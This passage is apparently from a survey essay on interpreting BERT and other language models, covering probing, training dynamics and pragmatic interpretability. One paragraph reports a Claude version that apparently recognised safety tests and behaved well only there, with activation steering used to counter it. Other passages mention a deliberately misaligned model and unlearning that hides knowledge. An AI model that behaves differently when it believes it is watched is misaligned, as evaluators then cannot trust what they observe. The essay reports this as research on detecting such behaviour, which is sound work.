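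BERT was trained mainly to fill in hidden words, and syntax helps with some of these words more than others. Predicting a hidden verb after "The keys to the cabinet" requires syntax, while the missing word in "Paris is the capital of ___" depends mostly on a fact. An analysis that started from this task would first establish which words need syntax, then look for the layers that supply it.

Marr's scheme can sort explanations but can't show which are true. Davies and Khakzar note that, without further interpretation, one can apply it to a trained network only trivially, by calling the vectors its representations and the whole pass through the layers its algorithm. The levels are also not independent, because knowing the machinery narrows down the possible algorithms, as He and colleagues explain. A 12-layer network can't carry out a hundred operations in strict sequence in one pass, so the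 number of layers can rule out an algorithm, even though a layer's label can't identify which algorithm the network uses.

### How the structure arose

Teleosemantics uses a network's training history to determine what its states represent. In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Naomi Saphra argues more broadly for studying that history. She compares researchers who study only finished models to creationists, who try to explain organisms without evolution. A structure in a network may have helped early in training and survived after it stopped being useful. Someone who studied only the finished network would be looking for a function the structure no longer has.

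By this standard, an explanation of syntax in the middle layers has to show how it came to be there. Researchers can study this directly because copies of a network saved during training can provide a complete record of its development, which they don't have for a species.

Saphra and Adam Lopez used such copies in 2019 to study a language model of an older design, and found that it learned parts of speech before the topics of texts. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues ran a much larger study of BERT. They started with public copies from five training runs of 2 million steps, but the first trained copy was from step 20,000, when the models already contained nearly their final amount of information on many tasks. They therefore retrained all five from the original starting weights and saved 29 earlier copies of each, bringing the total to 290 models. For each model and each of nine tasks, they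 trained a linear probe on a weighted mixture of all the layers.

The steepest improvement came between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and step 10,000 is only 0.5% of the way through training. After that, the tasks developed differently:

| Task | How the probe's score developed |
|---|---|
| Part of speech, topic | above 90% of the final score within about 10,000 steps |
| Grammatical links, coreference | most of the gain by 10,000 steps, then a slow rise until about 100,000 |
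| Named entities | still rising after 100,000 steps |
| Sentiment, inference between sentences | early growth, then a small further rise after 100,000 steps |
| Answering questions | some improvement after 100,000 steps, but mostly near the 50% baseline |

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that BERT learns syntax quickly, and that later progress comes mainly from world knowledge and better use of distant context.

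The table gives little support to the idea that BERT learns the pipeline from the bottom up, with skills learned early in low layers and later ones above them. Coreference and grammatical links level off at about the same time, although Tenney and colleagues found coreference at a greater depth. Topic levels off as early as part of speech, unlike in the 2019 study, possibly because a single word such as "hockey" can reveal the topic. Since each probe draws on all the layers, the scores also can't show where in the network a skill developed.

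A model's random starting weights have a lasting effect on how it stores information. Models with different starting weights stored information in directions more than 80 degrees apart, compared with about 60 degrees for models that differed only slightly in their training texts. The probe scores hardly differed, so training history seems to affect how BERT stores a property more than how well it learns it.

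Watching a network develop shows which change came first, but not whether it caused the later one. A study by Angelica Chen, Saphra and others, also from 2023, addressed this by altering the training of BERT-style models. In ordinary training, some attention heads rather suddenly began to connect grammatically linked words, and grammatical ability improved afterwards. When the researchers discouraged this attention pattern, the ability did not develop normally, which is much stronger evidence for a developmental explanation than the order of the two changes. Discouraging the pattern for only a short time produced a better model overall.

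Researchers now apply the same idea to the further training that specialises a general model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron before and after this training. They found that the training reuses functions the neurons already had, and they used the comparison to find the neurons behind behaviours that others had deliberately trained into a model.

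The main objection to developmental explanation is that history can't change how a finished network works. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly BERT's weights, the resulting network would choose the same verbs and respond the same way to every intervention, although it had learned nothing. An explanation of how BERT chooses "are" must also apply to this copy, so it can't depend on training. History can still explain why the structure exists and suggest where to look for it. A strict teleosemantic theory has the stranger consequence that the copy's states represent nothing.

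### What an explanation lets people do

A more practical standard is whether an explanation helps people predict, detect or fix something. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that understanding models better would help people set bounds on the errors the models might make. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) includes predicting behaviour in new situations among the field's aims.

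In December 2025, a research team at Google DeepMind announced that over the previous year it had made practical use its main standard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a change from ambitious reverse engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress with experiments. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends choosing a proxy task, an objective test that researchers can run today and that tracks their eventual goal.

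In one of Nanda's examples, which comes from Anthropic, a version of Claude showed no misaligned behaviour in safety tests, apparently because it recognised the tests. The testers recorded the model's internal activity on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on one like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference from its hidden states. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test, so the testers could measure its behaviour properly without explaining how it recognised a test.

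Nanda's own team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into many candidate features without needing labels. They helped the researchers find explanations that nobody had thought of. But simpler methods such as linear probes worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Linear probes, the pipeline's basic tool, therefore do well by this standard, even though researchers dispute what a probe's score means.

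Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms, but now gives more weight to describing models at "different levels of abstraction" and to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring only the text may miss something. Another is that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

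More abstract descriptions need not mention circuits or layers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. They tested the descriptions partly by whether they helped automated investigators that had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Investigators with the descriptions did better than those with the baseline tools.

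### Choosing a layer to read from

A crude depth explanation can pass a practical test of this kind. Anyone who trains a probe has to choose a layer, and "try the middle for syntax" is a prediction about which layer will work. In Jawahar and colleagues' agreement test with one misleading noun, layer 8 was best. Following the advice and choosing layer 7 instead would have lowered the score by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for layer 12 and 35.3 for layer 1.

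The advice to look for meaning in the top layers is less useful. On the five tasks that Jawahar and colleagues labelled semantic, layer 12 scores an average of 2.4 points below the best layer for each task, and it is the best layer for only one of them.

A rule like this should also be compared with trying every layer. For BERT, that means training 12 small probes, which takes so little compute that the rule saves almost nothing. The rule could save much more when a tool needs a lot of compute, such as one that requires training a new pair of language models to describe each layer of a large network, because it would give a rough idea of where to start.

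Depth already matters to people who build such tools. The Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens, reads concepts from the middle of a network by measuring how small changes in a hidden state affect later processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version with a separate linear map for each layer and a correction meant to make readings from early layers more faithful. In preliminary tests, it more reliably found the intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning.

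Choosing a layer is an easy test, however, because a property only has to be decodable there. The rule could work even if the layer neither computed nor used the property. Amodei's standard is harder to meet. "Middle layers do syntax" doesn't predict which sentences a model will get wrong, whereas an account of how the model finds the subject might predict errors on sentences that begin "The key to the cabinets".

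The more general objection to judging methods by practical use is that a method can pass the chosen test and still fail at its purpose. Shone and Dunlap examined "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. These methods lowered the models' scores on questions about the subject, but most of those tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Shone and Dunlap had to examine the neurons to see this, because the scores alone would have made the methods look successful.
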